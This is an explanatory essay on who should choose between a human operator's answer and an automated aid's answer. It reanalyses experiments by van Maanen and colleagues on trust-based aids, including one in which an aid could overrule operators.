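# Who should decide when to rely on an automated aid: the person, the aid or both

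## What a reliance decision is and who can make it

A reliance decision is the choice between two answers to the same problem, one from a person and one from an automated system. The person is called the operator. The system is called an aid if it produces its own answer rather than only supplying information. A program that labels each object on a radar screen as friendly or hostile is an aid, but the screen itself is not. Such pairs of operator and aid are common in aviation and health care, and armed forces also use them. The people who build them usually assume that the two will do better together than either would alone. Whether they do depends partly on how good each is at the task and partly on who chooses between their answers when they disagree.

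Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe a task that illustrates the problem. Students looked at about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, each for roughly three quarters of a second. About half of the photographs contained a soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees. A program, as the students understood it, scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggest a human figure, then displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. If a student saw only bushes and the program displayed "present", the student could not check, because the photograph was gone. The student's final answer had to rest on a judgement about which of the two was more likely to be right.

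That judgement is the reliance decision, and it takes a different skill from spotting soldiers. A student with sharp eyes may lose that advantage by following a bad program, while a student who knows their eyes are poor may do very well by following a good one.

### Trust, and the two ways of getting reliance wrong

People tend to follow what they trust, but trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that another party will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person is exposed to the consequences. An operator can trust an automated controller without relying on it, for instance when there is no time to switch it on. Operators also vary in how much they trust themselves, and a good deal of research suggests that they weigh this self-trust against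 their trust in the automation.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in an aid matches the aid's actual reliability. If an aid is right seven times in ten, an operator who thinks it is right nine times in ten trusts it too much, and one who thinks it is right five times in ten trusts it too little. An aid's stated confidence can also be calibrated. If it labels a large number of answers "80% sure" and 80% of them turn out to be right, its confidence is well calibrated.

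Over-reliance means following the aid when the operator's own answer was better, and under-reliance means keeping the operator's answer when the aid's was better. The older names for roughly these two failures, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Their third failure, abuse, occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effects on the people left working on it. Lee and See give real cases of over-reliance and under-reliance. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

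Misuse is slightly broader than over-reliance because it also covers failures to monitor a machine, where the operator may never have formed their own answer. Over-reliance in the strict sense requires an answer from the operator and one from the aid, and one of them must be right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 paper on how researchers measure reliance, counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, but if the operator was going to be wrong anyway, accepting the aid's wrong answer did not make the result worse. When the two answers agree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, an observer cannot tell whether the operator relied on the aid or reached the same view independently. A reliance decision can therefore be judged only when exactly one of the two is right.

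Disuse was common in early experiments. In one by Moes and colleagues (1999), described by Dzindolet and colleagues, students worked through 200 trials and then learned that their aid had made half as many errors as they had. Even so, 67% chose to ignore it. Dzindolet's own group found something similar with the soldier photographs. Students could earn a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and had to choose in advance whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Among those who had learned that the aid was far superior, 81% chose their own. In one of these experiments, nearly a quarter of the students said they trusted the aid less than themselves, but many others gave different reasons.

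The order in which the person and the aid answer seems to matter quite a lot, so these results don't show that people distrust machines in general. In those experiments, students saw the aid's answer only after committing to their own. In a related study the aid answered first, and the imbalance was reversed. Students erred in 27% of the cases where the aid was wrong and in 13% of those where it was right. This second comparison is rough, because nobody knows what the students would have answered without the aid, and some of the 27% would presumably have been errors anyway. The 67% and the 81% also describe a choice about a whole batch of trials, not a new choice at each disagreement.

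### Who can make the decision

The operator usually makes every reliance decision. Psychologists study this arrangement as a judge-advisor system, in which the aid gives advice and the operator judges whether to rely on it. A designer can try to help the operator make these decisions, for instance by displaying how often the operator and the aid have each been right so far.

The aid can also make the decision. *Closed-Loop Adaptive Decision Support Based on Automated Trust Assessment* (van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen, 2007) describes one way to do this. The operator and the aid each give an answer. Once the correct answer is known, the aid updates its estimates of how often the operator is right and how often it is right itself. The next time they disagree, the aid selects the answer of whichever has the higher estimate. The researchers call these estimates the aid's "trust", though the design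 requires only arithmetic on past right and wrong answers.

This arrangement, aid-made reliance, differs from automating the task because the operator still does the whole job and produces an answer. The aid then chooses between that answer and its own, and may well choose the operator's. This spares the operator the extra work of comparing the two answers and picking one, but not the work of answering, so the case for the arrangement has to rest mostly on better choices.

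Mixed arrangements lie between these two, with the operator making some reliance decisions and the aid making others. In one kind, the aid chooses and the operator can veto a choice that looks unacceptable. In another, the aid takes over once a threshold is passed. *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams* (van Maanen, 2010) sketches a scheme that combines the two. A support system uses everyone's past performance to estimate how far the operator's actual reliance departs from the best reliance. If the gap is small, the operator decides. If it is moderate, the system decides but gives the operator some time to veto, and if it is large, the system takes over.

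The third kind of mixture is metareliance, the 2007 work's term for deciding whose reliance decision to follow. Suppose the operator wants to use the operator's answer and the aid selects its own. A metareliance rule follows whichever of them has the better record of choosing between answers, rather than the better record at the task itself. This is attractive because someone who is mediocre at the task may be an excellent judge of when to give way. In the 2007 design, however, the aid applies the rule, so the operator's choice is followed only when the aid's estimates favour it. This gives the operator less power than a veto would.

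These designs aren't worth the trouble for every task. Van Maanen and colleagues restrict them to tasks where it isn't obvious in advance whether the person or the aid is better, where both can produce a complete answer, so that one can stand in for the other, and where there is some feedback about who was right. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. A student looking for soldiers in an experiment can learn the right answer a second later, but a doctor reading a scan may wait months for it or never get it.

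### How to score a reliance decision

A simple rule makes the arrangements comparable. Let *b* be the share of cases that both parties get right, *d* the share of split cases, and *q* the share of split cases in which the decider picks the right party. Then

accuracy = *b* + *d* × *q*

If the person and the aid are both right or both wrong, it makes no difference which one the decider follows, as long as the decider picks one of their answers. The choice matters only when one is right and the other is wrong, and in those cases the score depends entirely on *q*.

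Here are 100 invented cases:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 50 | 15 |
| Operator wrong | 25 | 10 |

The operator alone scores 50 + 15 = 65, and the aid alone scores 50 + 25 = 75. A perfect chooser, an imagined decider that picks the right answer whenever either party has it, would get all 40 split cases right and score 90. Nobody can reach 100 by choosing, because in ten cases neither party has the right answer. A decider who tosses a coin at every disagreement gets about 20 of the 40 split cases right and scores about 70, which is better than the operator alone.

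Suppose a real person makes the choice, someone reasonably sensible but not brilliant at it. In the 15 cases where only the operator is right, this person keeps the right answer in 9 and wrongly switches to the aid's answer in 6, which is over-reliance. In the 25 cases where only the aid is right, the person switches in 15 and keeps the wrong answer in 10, which is under-reliance. The person chooses correctly in 24 of these 40 cases, and the score is 74.

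A score of 74 is nine points better than the operator's score alone, so a study that made only this comparison would correctly show that the aid helps. But following the aid every time would have scored 75, because the aid is right in 25 of the 40 split cases. To beat that, a decider has to choose correctly in more than 25 of them. The person in the example did so in only 24, so weighing the two answers gave a slightly worse result than always following the aid.

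Both comparisons are needed, but researchers have not always made both. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites studies that test only whether person and AI together beat the person alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied a tougher test in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of 106 experiments that compared the combination with the better of the two working alone. MIT Sloan reports that the analysis covered 370 separate effects and that the combinations did "statistically significantly worse". This is an average over very different tasks, and many individual pairs may have done better, but it means that a combination can't be assumed to beat the better of the two.

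The scoring rule is limited because it counts every error the same. It fits the soldier experiment with the aid's answer first, where the instructions described both kinds of error as equally serious. But a hospital where a missed tumour matters far more than a false alarm might reasonably prefer the decider with the lower score.

### What a better chooser needs

The rule also gives the possible gain over the better party, which is *d* × (*q* − *s*), where *s* is the share of split cases that the better party gets right (here 25 out of 40, or 0.625). When the two parties are equally accurate, *s* is one half, and the formula becomes the one in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a theoretical paper in which the gain is the rate of disagreement multiplied by the amount by which the share of correct choices exceeds one half.

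So when the operator and the aid rarely disagree, even perfect choices between them gain little. If the operator is still right in 65 cases and the aid in 75, but the aid is right in every case the operator gets right, then both are right in 65 cases, only the aid in 10, and neither in 25. A perfect chooser scores 75, the same as the aid alone. At the other extreme, the two are never wrong together. Both are then right in 40 cases, only the operator in 25, and only the aid in 35, so a perfect chooser scores 100. The two accuracy figures are the same in all these examples, so whether a choice between the parties is worth making also depends on how much their errors overlap. According to a theorem in the 2026 paper, once the errors of the two are correlated beyond a certain threshold, no method of combining their answers by confidence will beat the better one.

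Good calibration about averages will not close the gap on its own either. In the first table, the aid is right 75 times in 100 and the operator 65. An operator who knows only these averages does best to follow the aid in every disagreement, which scores 75. Getting from 75 towards 90 takes some sign that separates the 15 cases where only the operator is right from the 25 where only the aid is, such as a clear glimpse of a helmet, or a photograph so dark that the program is likely to fail on it. Lee and See use a related term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Stated confidence is the natural candidate for such a sign, but according to the 2026 paper it can make the choice better than a coin toss only if the more confident party is also more likely to be right.

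The same limit applies when the aid makes the decision. Using a tally of past hits and misses, it will come to rely on whichever party is better overall. It can outperform that party only if the better party varies with time or the kind of case, and the tally is detailed enough to show this.

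## A pattern-prediction experiment in which the aid chose whom to follow

Van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen (2007), in *Aiding Human Reliance Decision Making Using Computational Models of Trust*, tested whether such a tally can beat a person's own judgement. They compared the reliance decisions of 43 students with those of an aid that kept count of past hits and misses. They also tested metareliance, in which the aid picks between the student's reliance decision and its own. The aid made better reliance decisions than the students, and metareliance brought no measurable improvement. But the aid was also much better than the students at the task itself, and always following it would have scored almost as well as using the tally.

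People often overrate or underrate themselves or the aid, even after practice, and if they misjudge one more than the other, they can follow the wrong one. An aid that only counts successes and failures doesn't have these biases, so the researchers expected it to choose better.

### Three buttons and six phases

The students had to predict which of three buttons, numbered 1, 2 and 3, would be correct next. They had read a story about a software company that wanted to try out its software on this task before using it for more complex work on naval ships. According to the story, people and the software were each right about 70% of the time. The correct buttons followed a repeating pattern of five numbers, which the researchers had partly scrambled so that nobody could learn it perfectly. Van Maanen's thesis, which reprints the paper, gives more detail for a sister experiment with the same task,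 where the pattern was 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and ten numbers in every hundred departed from it. Questionnaires showed that the students did not suspect any randomness and thought there was a complicated rule they had yet to find.

The researchers prepared the aid's answers beforehand by further scrambling the correct sequence, so that about 70% of the answers were right. The errors fell at random and nothing on the screen explained the answers, so students had no way to anticipate a wrong one.

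A trial in the full design has six phases. In one example from the paper, the student predicts 3 (phase 1) and the aid predicts 2 (phase 2). After seeing both predictions, the student makes a reliance decision by giving a final answer, and stays with 3 (phase 3). The aid also makes a reliance decision and selects its own prediction, 2 (phase 4). Because the two decisions conflict, the aid has to choose which to follow, and it chooses its own (phase 5). The correct button, 2, then lights up (phase 6).

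Only four of these phases took place in the laboratory. The data came from an experiment that van Dongen and van Maanen published in 2006. Each student received 35 euros and did two runs of 101 trials. The researchers computed phases 4 and 5 afterwards from the recorded answers. This is a sound way to find out what the aid would have chosen, because neither the correct sequence nor the aid's predictions depended on what the students did, but it cannot show how the students would have behaved if the aid had overruled them.

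### From a record to a choice

What the researchers call the aid's trust in a party is an estimate of one number, *θ*, the probability that the party's answer is right. The aid cannot observe *θ*, only a record of right and wrong answers. It therefore keeps a distribution over all the values from 0 to 1 that *θ* might have, in which the values that fit the record well get more weight. The researchers used a standard kind, the Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, *r* and *s*:

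density of *θ* ∝ *θ*ʳ⁻¹ (1 − *θ*)ˢ⁻¹

Roughly, *r* counts successes and *s* counts failures. (This *s* is unrelated to the *s* in the scoring rule, which stood for the share of split cases.) The aid's trust is the mean of the distribution, *r* / (*r* + *s*).

The aid has no record before the first trial, so the researchers set *r* = 1 and *s* = 2. Trust then starts at one third, the chance of guessing the right button out of three.

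Suppose a party gets *n* of the first *N* trials right. For a given *θ*, the probability of this record is proportional to *θ*ⁿ (1 − *θ*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies this by the starting distribution. The two expressions have the same form, so their exponents add, and the result is another Beta distribution with *r* + *n* in place of *r* and *s* + *N* − *n* in place of *s*. The aid therefore adds one to *r* after every right answer and one to *s* after every wrong answer.

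If the student is right in six of ten trials and the aid in seven, the student's numbers become *r* = 1 + 6 = 7 and *s* = 2 + 4 = 6, which gives a trust of 7/13, or 0.54. The aid's become *r* = 8 and *s* = 5, which gives 8/13, or 0.62. The next time they disagree, the aid selects its own answer. If the student was right, both now have a trust of 8/14. One more trial of the same kind puts the student ahead at 9/15 against 8/15, so the aid selects the student's answer until the aid's trust is higher again.

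The example leaves out a discount factor between 0 and 1, by which the aid multiplies the old evidence before adding the latest result. At 1, every past trial counts in full, and at 0 only the latest one counts. Van Maanen and colleagues do not report the value they used, but if it were 0.9, a result from ten trials ago would carry about a third of the weight of a new one. Discounting lets the estimates keep up with a student who is learning the pattern or losing concentration, but it also makes them less stable, since a short lucky streak can make the weaker party look better.

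Both parties face the same trials, so *r* + *s* is always the same for both. A trial that both get right or both get wrong changes their numbers by the same amount, so only split trials, which one party gets right and the other gets wrong, can change who is ahead. The aid therefore follows whichever party has been right on more of the split trials so far, with recent trials counting for more. It ignores the width of the distribution, which shows how certain the estimate is, so it chooses the leader whether the lead is one trial or twenty.

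For metareliance, the aid keeps two more estimates in the same way, one of how often the student's reliance decisions have been right and one of how often its own have.

### What each decider scored

When the students made the reliance decisions, 66% of the final answers were right. The figure was 70% when the aid made them and 69% under metareliance, according to the closed-loop paper that van Maanen and colleagues published on the same data. The students improved from 65% in their first run to 67% in their second, while the aid scored 70% in both. The two papers differ on whether the students' small improvement was statistically significant. Both report that the two arrangements in which the aid had the last word did better than the students, and that the difference between those arrangements could easily be chance.

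Split trials made up 47.64% of the total. The students followed the right party in 58.65% of them, and the aid did so in 66.38%. The researchers attributed the gap to limits of attention and memory, and to biases in how people weigh successes and failures. Memory was bound to matter, because the students saw no history of past answers and were not allowed to write anything down, whereas the aid had its running count.

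The aid made better reliance decisions than the students it advised, but the much cruder rule of always taking the aid's answer would have done so too. On trials where the aid and the student disagreed, the aid was right in 65.81% of cases and the student in 34.19%. Always taking the aid's answer would therefore have scored 65.81% on these trials, compared with 66.38% for the trust model. Over all trials, the difference is about a quarter of a percentage point, or roughly one extra right answer in every four runs.

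The published averages show roughly how the other possible deciders would have done, although van Maanen and colleagues do not report these figures. The aid was right in about 70% of all trials. It was right and the student wrong in 0.4764 × 65.81 = 31.4%, so both must have been right in about 38.6%. The student alone was right in another 0.4764 × 34.19 = 16.3%, so the students' own first predictions were right in about 55% of trials. A perfect chooser would also have been right in all of the 47.6% of trials in which only the aid or only the student was right, for a total of 38.6 + 47.6, or about 86%.

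| Who or what decides | Right choices on split trials | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| Always the student's first prediction | 34% | 55% (calculated) |
| A coin toss at every disagreement | 50% | 62% (calculated) |
| The student | 59% | 66% |
| Always the aid's prediction | 66% | 70% |
| The aid, using its tally | 66% | 70% |
| Metareliance | not reported | 69% |
| A perfect chooser | 100% | 86% (calculated) |

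Multiplying averages this way is inexact because students differed from one another and occasionally gave a final answer that neither they nor the aid had predicted. It still seems close enough, since it gives 66.5% for the students' choices and 70.2% for the aid's, compared with the reported 66% and 70%.

The aid raised the students' scores from about 55% to 66%. But they would have scored about four points higher if they had always followed the aid instead of weighing its answer against their own each time.

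The table also shows that a perfect chooser would have been right 16 percentage points more often than someone who always followed the aid. Nobody achieved that gain, and choosing by the tally achieved almost none of it. The students' and the aid's errors overlapped no more than chance would produce, so a decider with the right information would have had plenty of room to improve on the aid. If the students and the aid had been right or wrong independently, both would have been right in 0.55 × 0.70 = 38.5% of trials, almost exactly the calculated figure.

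Running averages point to the same choice whether the student has just lost track of the pattern or is certain of the next number. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) argue in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, which dates from the late 1980s, that without some cue to tell such trials apart, considering the advice each time is worse than routinely accepting it or routinely ignoring it.

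A perfect chooser may be an unfair standard for anyone who lacks a cue of this kind. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes as a benchmark the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker who faces the same task as the real ones. In the pattern task, a rational decision-maker who knew only the two averages would follow the aid in every disagreement. By this standard, the students lost about seven points on the split trials and the tally lost nothing. A rational student might have done even better by using their sense of how sure they were on each trial, but the published figures do not show how good that sense was.

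The tally should have one advantage over the standing instruction, because it can detect when a student is more accurate than the aid. The students' share of the split trials averaged 34.19%, with a standard deviation of 12.44 points. If the shares followed a normal curve, the student was more accurate in about one run in ten, and a decider who knew in advance which runs those were would have scored about 67% on the split trials. The tally scored roughly halfway between the aid's 65.81% and that figure, which is respectable for a rule that has to learn during the run, but the gain is small because the aid is nearly always more accurate.

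The researchers set the aid's accuracy at 70% because they expected the students to do about equally well, which would have made it hard to choose between them. The students instead scored about 15 points lower, and the tally succeeded mostly because it detected that gap. If the student and the aid had been equally accurate and their ability had stayed the same, the tally's choices on trials where they disagreed would have been no better than chance.

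### What was left for metareliance

Van Maanen and colleagues also concluded from their data that letting the aid make every reliance decision does not give an optimal result, and that metareliance could improve on it. In 22.04% of all trials, exactly one of the two reliance decisions was right. The aid's was right in 59.15% of these trials and the student's in 40.85%, a share significantly greater than zero.

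The conclusion is true, but the test gives it very little support, because even someone who departed from the aid's choices at random would sometimes be right. The aid chose the wrong party on 33.62% of split trials, so such a person would be right about 34% of the time. The students' 40.85% should be compared with that figure, not with zero. In the closing chapter of his thesis, van Maanen describes the students' better decisions as occurring "above chance", although the paper's only test is against zero.

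The students' share is about seven points above that of a random chooser. This difference is calculated from averages and nobody has tested it, but it suggests that the students had some feel for when to rely on their own predictions. They may have sensed on which trials their own prediction was good. Or the better students may have relied on their own predictions more often throughout, which would raise the average even if no student could tell which trials those were.

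Even so, 41% is less than half, so siding with the student every time the two reliance decisions conflicted would lose more than it gained. Metareliance can help only if it picks out the conflicts in which the student is right. Doing this perfectly would add 0.2204 × 40.85, or about 9 points, and bring the total from 70% to about 79%. The perfect chooser's 86% is another 7 points higher because of split trials on which the student and the aid both chose the wrong party. No rule for deciding between their choices could recover those points.

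The rule that the researchers actually used got 59.80% of the conflicts right, against 59.15% for the aid's own reliance decisions. The difference is not statistically significant (p = .81), and in the closed-loop paper's overall figures metareliance was a point lower. The rule was limited for the same reason as the tally, which is that an average of past choices shows only who chooses better overall. For most students this was the aid, so the rule gave little reason to follow anyone else. It also had very little data to work with, since an average run contained only about 22 trials in which exactly one reliance decision was right, and only about 11 of them would have occurred by the halfway point.

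The researchers expected people to sometimes make the better reliance decision because people often know why they are performing badly, which an aid cannot detect. For example, a student knows when they have just been distracted. But the researchers' model uses only hits and misses, so the rule that was supposed to exploit this knowledge did not include it.

To illustrate how much judging the advice might help, Lehner and colleagues imagine an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time, with independent errors, much as in the pattern task. If the user accepts the advice half the time without any sense of when it is good, and has less time to solve the problem after rejecting it, the pair scores 55%, which is worse than either alone. If the user is a decent judge of the advice, accepting it in 70% of the cases where it is right and 30% of the cases where it is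 wrong, the score rises to 66%, which is still below the aid's 70%.

That second result depends heavily on the lost time. Lehner and colleagues assume that users who turn down the aid's advice are right in only 40% of cases, because considering the advice has used up some of their time. In the pattern task, the student makes a prediction before seeing the aid's, so considering the aid's prediction takes no time away from the student's own. If the user's accuracy stayed at 60%, the same powers of judgement would give 74%.

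In another of Lehner and colleagues' examples, the user correctly forecasts seven times in ten whether their own solution will be right, and uses the aid only when they expect to be wrong. If making this forecast takes no time, the pair again scores 74%, even though the user knows nothing about when the aid goes wrong. A metareliance rule could have used the same kind of knowledge by asking the students how sure they were of each prediction and giving their choice more weight when they were sure. Students may not be as good at judging their own accuracy as the imaginary user.

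Other cues could come from the aid. Lehner and colleagues suggest building in rules that flag when its advice is doubtful, for instance when much of the data is missing. They also cite an experiment by Lehner and Zirk (1987) in which people performed dramatically better with even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked. Neither such rules nor an understanding of the aid could help in the pattern task, because the researchers had distributed the aid's errors at random. Random errors make the comparison cleaner but remove much of what a person might contribute. Van Maanen and colleagues acknowledge that people in real settings have additional cues for judging whom to trust.

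### Why the students kept their own answers

The aid was so much better than the students that they should have followed it in nearly every disagreement. A second study in van Maanen's thesis looks at why people doing this task don't. Its 79 students did 40 practice trials and then two blocks of 100. Forty of them made a prediction before seeing the aid's, as in the 2007 experiment, and the other 39 saw the aid's prediction first. After each block, all the students estimated how often they had been right and how often the aid had.

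Students who predicted first followed the aid in 52% of disagreements. If the students in the 2007 data followed it at the same rate on split trials, then for every 100 such trials they would have kept a wrong prediction of their own about 28 times and abandoned a right one about 14 times. Under-reliance would then have caused twice as many errors as over-reliance.

The same estimate implies that the students followed the aid in 58% of the trials where it alone was right, and in 40% of those where it alone was wrong. If they had kept these habits with an aid that was only as accurate as they were, as the researchers had hoped it would be, they would have chosen correctly on about 59% of split trials. A tally would have chosen correctly on 50%, because there would have been no difference in accuracy to detect. This would have reversed the result of the 2007 experiment. The projection is rough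 and assumes that the students' advantage came from telling trials apart rather than from differences between students. But it is a reason not to conclude from the experiment that aids generally choose better than people.

The students under-relied on the aid partly because they underrated it. On average they estimated that it was right 63% of the time, about seven points too low, even though they saw the correct answer after every trial. They estimated their own accuracy at 48.5%, which was four points too low. (Their true accuracy was thus about 52% or 53%, close to the 55% calculated for the 2007 students.) With practice they judged themselves more accurately, and by the second block the remaining error was no longer significant, but their estimate of the aid stayed eight points too low. They also seem to have been more forgiving of themselves, since they were more likely to attribute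 their own errors than the aid's to temporary causes or to causes beyond anyone's control.

This cannot be the main reason, because even by the students' own estimates the aid was ahead by 14.5 points. A student who believed this and had nothing else to go on should have followed the aid every time. The thesis sets a less demanding standard, under which students who consider the aid 30% more reliable than themselves (63 against 48.5) should follow it at least 30% more often than themselves, or in at least about 57% of disagreements. They followed it in 52%, so by this standard the shortfall was only about five points. The published test does not show that this shortfall is real, because it compares the 52% with an even split and not with 57%.

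Something other than estimated accuracy evidently influenced the students' choices, and it may have been that they could not follow the aid's reasoning. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the understandability of their own way of deciding at 0.64 and the aid's at −0.93. Students with a larger gap between the two ratings kept to their own predictions more, even after accounting for how reliable they thought they and the aid were. The aid's low rating was reasonable, since its answers had no reasoning behind them. But the study did not compare students who received an explanation with students who did not, so it cannot show that a clearer aid would have led more of them to follow it.

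The order of the two answers mattered less here than in the experiments with camouflaged soldiers. Students' final answers matched the aid's in 72.5% of trials when they predicted first and in 72.2% when the aid did. A difference appeared only among students who rated themselves above the aid, who matched it in 68% of trials if they had predicted first and in 72% if they had not, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance (p = .056). These two groups are hard to compare, because students who saw the aid's answer first were rating predictions they had made with its help, and they rated their own performance much higher than students who predicted first. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compares the same two orders again, together with the effect of explanations.

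Van Maanen's thesis recommends that designers show people how accurate they and the aid have been, while correcting for the extra weight that people give to failures. It also recommends making the aid's reasoning and the sources of its errors visible. In the pattern task, better knowledge of average accuracy could at most have brought the students up to the aid's 70%. Showing the sources of error could help more, because people might then see which answers to doubt, provided the errors have visible causes.

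The thesis also advises holding people responsible for the outcome, because students who felt more responsible were more likely to accept the aid's answer when it contradicted theirs. This is its most surprising finding, because people who feel responsible might be expected to insist on their own judgement. The thesis suggests that giving up a first answer takes effort, which people make only if they care about the result. Trust, understandability and responsibility contributed about equally, and together accounted for 38% of the variation in how much students relied on themselves. The finding on responsibility, like the one on understandability, is a correlation. The tests also count each student's two blocks as separate observations, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

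If responsibility does matter in this way, aid-made reliance may weaken the human predictions it depends on, because people who no longer have the final say may feel less responsible and put less effort into predicting. The replay of 2007 could not reveal any such loss of effort, because the students had made all their predictions believing that the final choice was theirs. Van Maanen's thesis suggests that metareliance might show a benefit with live operators for a similar reason, since people who keep part of the decision are less likely to become complacent than people who have lost most of it.

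## A drone-footage experiment in which the aid could overrule the operator

The 2007 experiment left open how people behave when an aid actually overrules them. In *Effects of Reliance Support on Team Performance by Advising and Adaptive Autonomy*, Van Maanen, Wisse and colleagues (2011) let an aid do this during the task. The aid estimated how much each operator trusted the available advice, and took over the decision whether to rely on it when that trust differed too much from what past results justified. Scores did not rise. Operators were also less satisfied than with a milder form of help, which showed them arrows for over-trust and under-trust but left the decision to them. But the experiment was so small that it could easily have missed a useful gain or a real loss.

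### Three answers for every area

The 18 participants worked in pairs, at separate computers and without talking. Both members of a pair watched the same simulated video from two drones and classified 98 areas as places for ground troops to attack, help or leave alone. The right answer depended on a point total, in which a tank scored 2, a rebel 1, a civilian −1 and a car −2. A high total meant attack, a clearly negative one meant help, and a total near zero meant leave alone. Halfway through each session, the task became harder, with about twice as many objects per area and partial camouflage.

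For each area, the two participants and the aid each gave an answer. Each participant then saw all three answers and chose whether to follow their own, their partner's or the aid's. The screen then showed which answer was correct. The aid was right in about 80% of the easy areas and 70% of the difficult ones. The researchers chose these rates so that none of the three was the obvious one to follow.

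Every participant did one session without support, one with arrows and one with takeover, and the order varied between pairs.

### When the aid stepped in

Both kinds of support compared two estimates. One was the trust that the participant actually had in each adviser (counting the participant as an adviser too), which the aid inferred with a model of human trust that the researchers had fitted to each person in an extra session. The other was the trust that a rational agent would have had on the same record, which came from the trust model of the 2007 experiment. Both run from 0 to 1. For each adviser,

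gap = estimated actual trust − rational trust

A positive gap means over-trust and a negative one means under-trust. In the arrows condition, an arrow appeared beside an adviser when the gap exceeded 0.08 in either direction. The researchers describe an upward arrow as advice to rely more on that adviser, but under their formula it would indicate over-trust. This is presumably a misprint, since arrows pointing the wrong way would probably have lowered the scores.

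To determine whether to take over, the aid added the absolute values of the three gaps. Up to a total of 0.20, the participant made the reliance decision. Between 0.20 and 0.25, the aid's choice counted unless the participant pressed a key to confirm their own. From 0.25 upwards, the aid decided alone. It followed whichever adviser had the highest rational trust, which could well be the participant.

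A sum of gaps is an odd measure of whether someone is about to choose badly, because the choice depends on how they rank the advisers, not on their overall level of trust. Suppose the record justifies a trust of 0.75 in the aid, 0.70 in the participant and 0.60 in the partner. A participant who trusts all three 0.10 too much has a total gap of 0.30 and loses the decision, even though they rank the advisers correctly and would have followed the aid anyway. Another participant swaps the first two figures, trusting the aid at 0.70 and themselves at 0.75. Their total gap is only 0.10, so they keep the decision and follow the wrong adviser. That mistake does little harm, because the two advisers are almost equally good, but the first participant loses control without any improvement in the decision.

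The thresholds were also low. The researchers set the 0.08 threshold at the average gap in a pilot study, to be certain that the support would intervene. Three gaps of that size add up to 0.24, so a participant with average gaps would already have had to confirm each choice and would have been close to losing the choice. The paper gives no count of how often the aid took over.

### Scores and satisfaction

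A correct final decision carried no penalty. The penalty was a full point for attacking an area that needed help, for the reverse error, or for making no decision, and half a point for any error that involved leaving an area alone. The score is 1 minus the average penalty, so it is not the share of correct decisions.

| Condition | Average score | Standard deviation | Median satisfaction (1 to 5) |
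|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.872 | 0.068 | not asked |
| Arrows | 0.894 | 0.045 | 3 |
| Takeover | 0.870 | 0.053 | 2 |

The differences in score were not statistically significant (p = .15). In their abstract, the researchers describe scores with support as "somewhat higher". This is true of the arrows, but the average score with takeover was slightly lower than with no support.

The test's degrees of freedom (2 and 24) imply that it covered 13 people, and the researchers do not explain what happened to the other five. The test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly 0.03 either way for the difference between any two conditions, so takeover could have raised the true score by about 0.02 or lowered it by about 0.03. In the 2007 data, the aid's choices increased the share of right answers by four percentage points, which would be 0.02 to 0.04 on this scale. An effect of that size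 might have gone undetected here.

In their discussion, van Maanen and his co-authors also give a simpler reason to expect no gain, which is that the aid's reliance decisions were not significantly better than the operators'. The researchers had deliberately made the advisers similar, so the aid lacked the large lead in accuracy it had in 2007. Operators who always followed an aid that was right in about 75% of areas would score at most 0.875, even if all its errors were of the less heavily penalised kind. Without any support, the operators scored 0.872, about as well as they could have done by always following the aid.

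Takeover even had a small built-in advantage. If a participant failed to respond in time when the total gap was above 0.20, the aid's choice counted, whereas participants without support lost a full point for a missed decision.

The difference in satisfaction was significant (p = .02). The researchers had predicted it, reasoning that people dislike handing over control while they feel responsible for the outcome, and they suspect that it made participants less dedicated to the task. But the participants may have objected to this particular aid rather than to takeover in general. An aid that overrules people who were about to choose correctly would annoy almost anyone, and we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right. The arrows weren't especially popular either, with a median rating at the middle of a scale from "terrible" to "fantastic".

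### Whether weaker operators gained more

Van Maanen, Wisse and colleagues did report one strong positive result. Participants who scored lower without support gained more from it, with correlations of −.76 for the arrows and −.74 for takeover. If the effect were real, it would be a good argument for mixed reliance, because a designer could leave skilled operators alone and give the aid more authority over weaker ones.

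This comparison can mislead because it uses the unsupported score twice, as the measure of skill and as the number the researchers subtracted from the supported score to calculate the gain. Suppose a participant who normally scores 0.87 has a bad ten minutes without support and scores 0.82. If they return to 0.87 in the next session, with support, they look like a weak operator who gained 0.05. Likewise, someone who was lucky without support looks like a strong operator whom the support harmed.

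The size of this effect is easy to work out. If a person's unsupported score *X* and supported score *Y* had nothing to do with each other, the correlation between the gain *Y* − *X* and *X* would be

−σ_X / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)

where σ is the standard deviation of each score. With equal standard deviations this is −.71. With the ones in the table it is −.83 for the arrows and −.79 for takeover. The correlations that the researchers found are slightly weaker than these, so chance variation alone could have produced them.

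The gain from arrows to takeover does not have this flaw, because it is calculated without the unsupported score. Its correlation with that score was −.13 (p = .65), so weaker operators did not benefit noticeably more from takeover than from arrows. This leaves open whether both kinds of support helped them equally. Scores varied less with support than without it, as expected if the weakest participants gained most, but with 13 people that may well be chance too. Another finding counts against the idea that the weakest gained most. Support helped people no more in the difficult half of the task than in the easy half, although the researchers had expected it to help most where people struggled.

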